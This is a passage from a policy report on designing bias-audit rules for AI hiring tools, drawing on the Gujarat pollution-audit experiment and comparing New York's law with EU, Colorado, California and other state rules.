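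- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

Late in the second year, the researchers also re-checked factories under the old system.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
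| Re-check readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants (percentage points) | 29 | 5 |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The last row shows the gap between the share of readings auditors reported as legal and the share the re-checks found legal. The new system reduced this gap by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

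Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Part of that difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the cuts came from the worst polluters. Those factories had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

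Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four parts, but reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300, and caution that the effects might fade over time if the re-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### How far the experiment applies to software

Re-checks should work at least as well for hiring tools. Unlike pollution levels, the log of a tool's past decisions doesn't change from day to day, so an inspector who copies the log should get exactly the auditor's figures. If the agency re-checks a random 20% of audits, an auditor's chance of escaping detection falls from 80% with one falsified report to 11% with ten.

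Duflo and colleagues argue that re-checks would be weak on their own, because clients would still seek out lenient auditors. Random assignment removes that incentive, and a register of tools would make it practical. Employers would each pay a set fee into a fund, and the agency would assign each employer a qualified auditor. Hiring tools vary more than factory chimneys, and auditors need time to learn a new tool. The researchers suggest longer assignments in such cases, so a rule might assign auditors for three years. Bonuses for accuracy make sense for calculating a ratio, which has a correct answer, but not for judging whether a job requirement is justified.

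The benefits may be smaller in New York for two reasons. Auditors in Gujarat falsified readings to get them under a legal limit. New York has no such limit, and many of its published audits report ratios below 0.8, so there may be less falsification to remove. Gujarat's new system also produced no statistically significant change in the share of factories that submitted audits. In the first year, the share was 70% under the new system and 74% under the old one, and in the second year it was 70% and 64%. Missing audits are a major problem in New York too, and assigning auditors at random will not fix it without registration and penalties.

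### Central filing and publication

The agency should receive every audit and keep every version. Researchers would no longer have to search websites for audits, which has taken them hundreds of hours, and an employer could no longer replace an old audit without anyone noticing. If audits were filed in a format that software can read, the agency could also automatically flag ratios above 1, missing dates and results identical to another company's.

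It is harder to decide whether the public should see everything. The risk of a lawsuit gives employers a reason to keep low ratios private, so they might report more of them to the agency if filings were confidential. But the public would then rely entirely on the agency, and the State Comptroller found many potential violations that DCWP had missed. Most of what anyone knows about the quality of New York's audits comes from outsiders who read the published ones.

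The best compromise is to give the agency the full report, the data and the vendor's technical documents in confidence, and to publish the table of counts, rates and ratios online under the employer's name. Because a count of one or two could identify a person, the agency could combine several years of results for very small groups before publishing them.

Some employers want legal protection in return for honest reporting. Raghavan and Kim reject immunity for passing an audit because it would give firms a strong reason to choose data that produce a pass. Immunity for publishing a bad result would avoid that problem but leave the rejected applicants without a remedy. A city or state also could not protect employers from federal claims.

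Leniency under the audit law itself is easier to defend. An employer that finds and reports its own mistake could avoid a fine for it, unless the employer submitted false data. Connecticut's new law instead rewards careful testing when an employer faces a discrimination claim, without deciding the case in advance. It lets courts and the state's human rights commission consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they evaluate the claim, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

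### A duty to respond to a bad result

In New York an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool. A new rule should require the employer to respond in writing within, say, 60 days. The response would identify which part of the tool causes the gap, give evidence that this part is relevant to the job, and list the alternatives the employer tried. An employer without such evidence should stop using that part until it has some.

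The rule should require employers to explain a low ratio rather than reach a particular one. A low ratio can have an innocent cause, and a fixed target would encourage changes that help a tool pass without making it fairer. A target would also strengthen the federal government's argument that such laws push employers to make decisions by race. A duty to explain is legally safer, though employers may still adjust their tools to avoid writing the explanation.

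The drafter also has to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. Cen and Alur compare this choice to a legal presumption. A statistical test starts from an assumption that one side has to overturn, so whoever picks the assumption decides who bears the burden of proof. In the sample table, the ratio is 0.67 and the interval runs from 0.54 to 0.82. If the rule assumes that the true ratio is at least 0.8 until the data show otherwise, the employer does not have to respond, because the interval includes 0.8. The employer must respond if the rule instead requires it to show that the ratio is at least 0.8.

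The first assumption rewards employers for having little data, since a small sample rarely proves anything. The second would force many small employers with fair tools to write explanations. A reasonable compromise is to require a response when the ratio is below 0.8 and the interval excludes 1, as it does here, and to require more data when the sample is too small to detect a serious gap.

### Penalties

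A fine deters an employer only if the agency is likely to notice the violation. For an employer that cares only about money:

> fine needed = expected cost of publishing ÷ chance of detection

If publishing a low ratio has an expected cost of $50,000, as in the earlier example, the fine has to exceed $5 million to deter violations when the chance of detection is 1%, but only $100,000 when it is 50%. By raising the chance of detection, registration deters violations more than a large increase in fines would, and it is probably easier to pass.

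New York's law counts each day of unlawful use as a separate violation, and a new rule should also count each tool separately. Submitting false data should carry a much larger fine than filing late. The agency should also be able to order an employer to stop using a tool that has no audit. Large companies may treat any fixed fine as a minor expense, so the maximum could depend on revenue.

Many laws give firms time to correct a violation before penalizing them. According to a Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), Colorado's law until 2030 allows 60 days, unless the violation is deliberate or repeated. This is fair to an employer that misunderstood the rule. But if every employer gets a correction period, an employer loses nothing by waiting to comply until the agency writes to it. The rule could offer the period only to employers that have registered.

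### How other laws are built

None of the main laws outside New York City requires employers to publish an independent bias audit of hiring tools. Most rely on notices to applicants, ordinary discrimination law or the developer's own checks.

| Law | Main requirements | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider assesses a hiring tool before selling it and manages its risks; the employer oversees its use | Hiring duties start on 2 December 2027 |
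| Colorado's AI law | Notice, an explanation after an adverse decision, correction of errors, human review in some cases | Due to start on 1 January 2027; rules still in draft |
| Colorado's insurance rules | Insurers supervise their data and models; a 2023 draft would make life insurers test outcomes by estimated race | Supervision rules in force; testing rule apparently still a draft |
| California's privacy rules | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or appeal | Start on 1 January 2027 |
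| California's employment rules | Discrimination law covers automated tools; employers keep records for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| New Jersey's civil rights rules | Disparate-impact liability covers automated tools | In force since December 2025 |
| Illinois's human rights law | Ban on AI with a discriminatory effect; notice to employees | In force since January 2026; detailed notice rules postponed |
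| Connecticut's AI law | Notice of the tool, its purpose and its data | Main hiring duties start in October 2027 |

Several of these laws have been weakened or delayed. Colorado's 2024 act would have imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but in May 2026, before the act took effect, the state replaced it with a law that drops this duty (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)). Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticizes its exemptions for many industries that are likely to use such tools. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the law further, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was on hold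 because of the suit.

The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for hiring tools by 16 months without changing their substance (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU only gave itself more time. The Act will not be fully in effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

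An audit rule could copy an incentive in California's privacy rules. A business normally has to let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring decisions if the business uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to perform, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. An employer that wants the exception has a reason to collect evidence that the tool works and to test it for bias. The rules would be stronger if the employer had to file that evidence.

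Colorado also shows why a rule needs realistic starting dates. The state was still holding a hearing on its draft on 26 October, about two months before the law was due to start. The attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw objects that the promise is not binding and asks for at least 12 months after the final rules appear. An audit rule can require registration without that delay, since an employer can fill in a short form within weeks. The first full audits should come later, because an employer needs a year to collect applicants' demographic data and record which version of the system was used for each decision.
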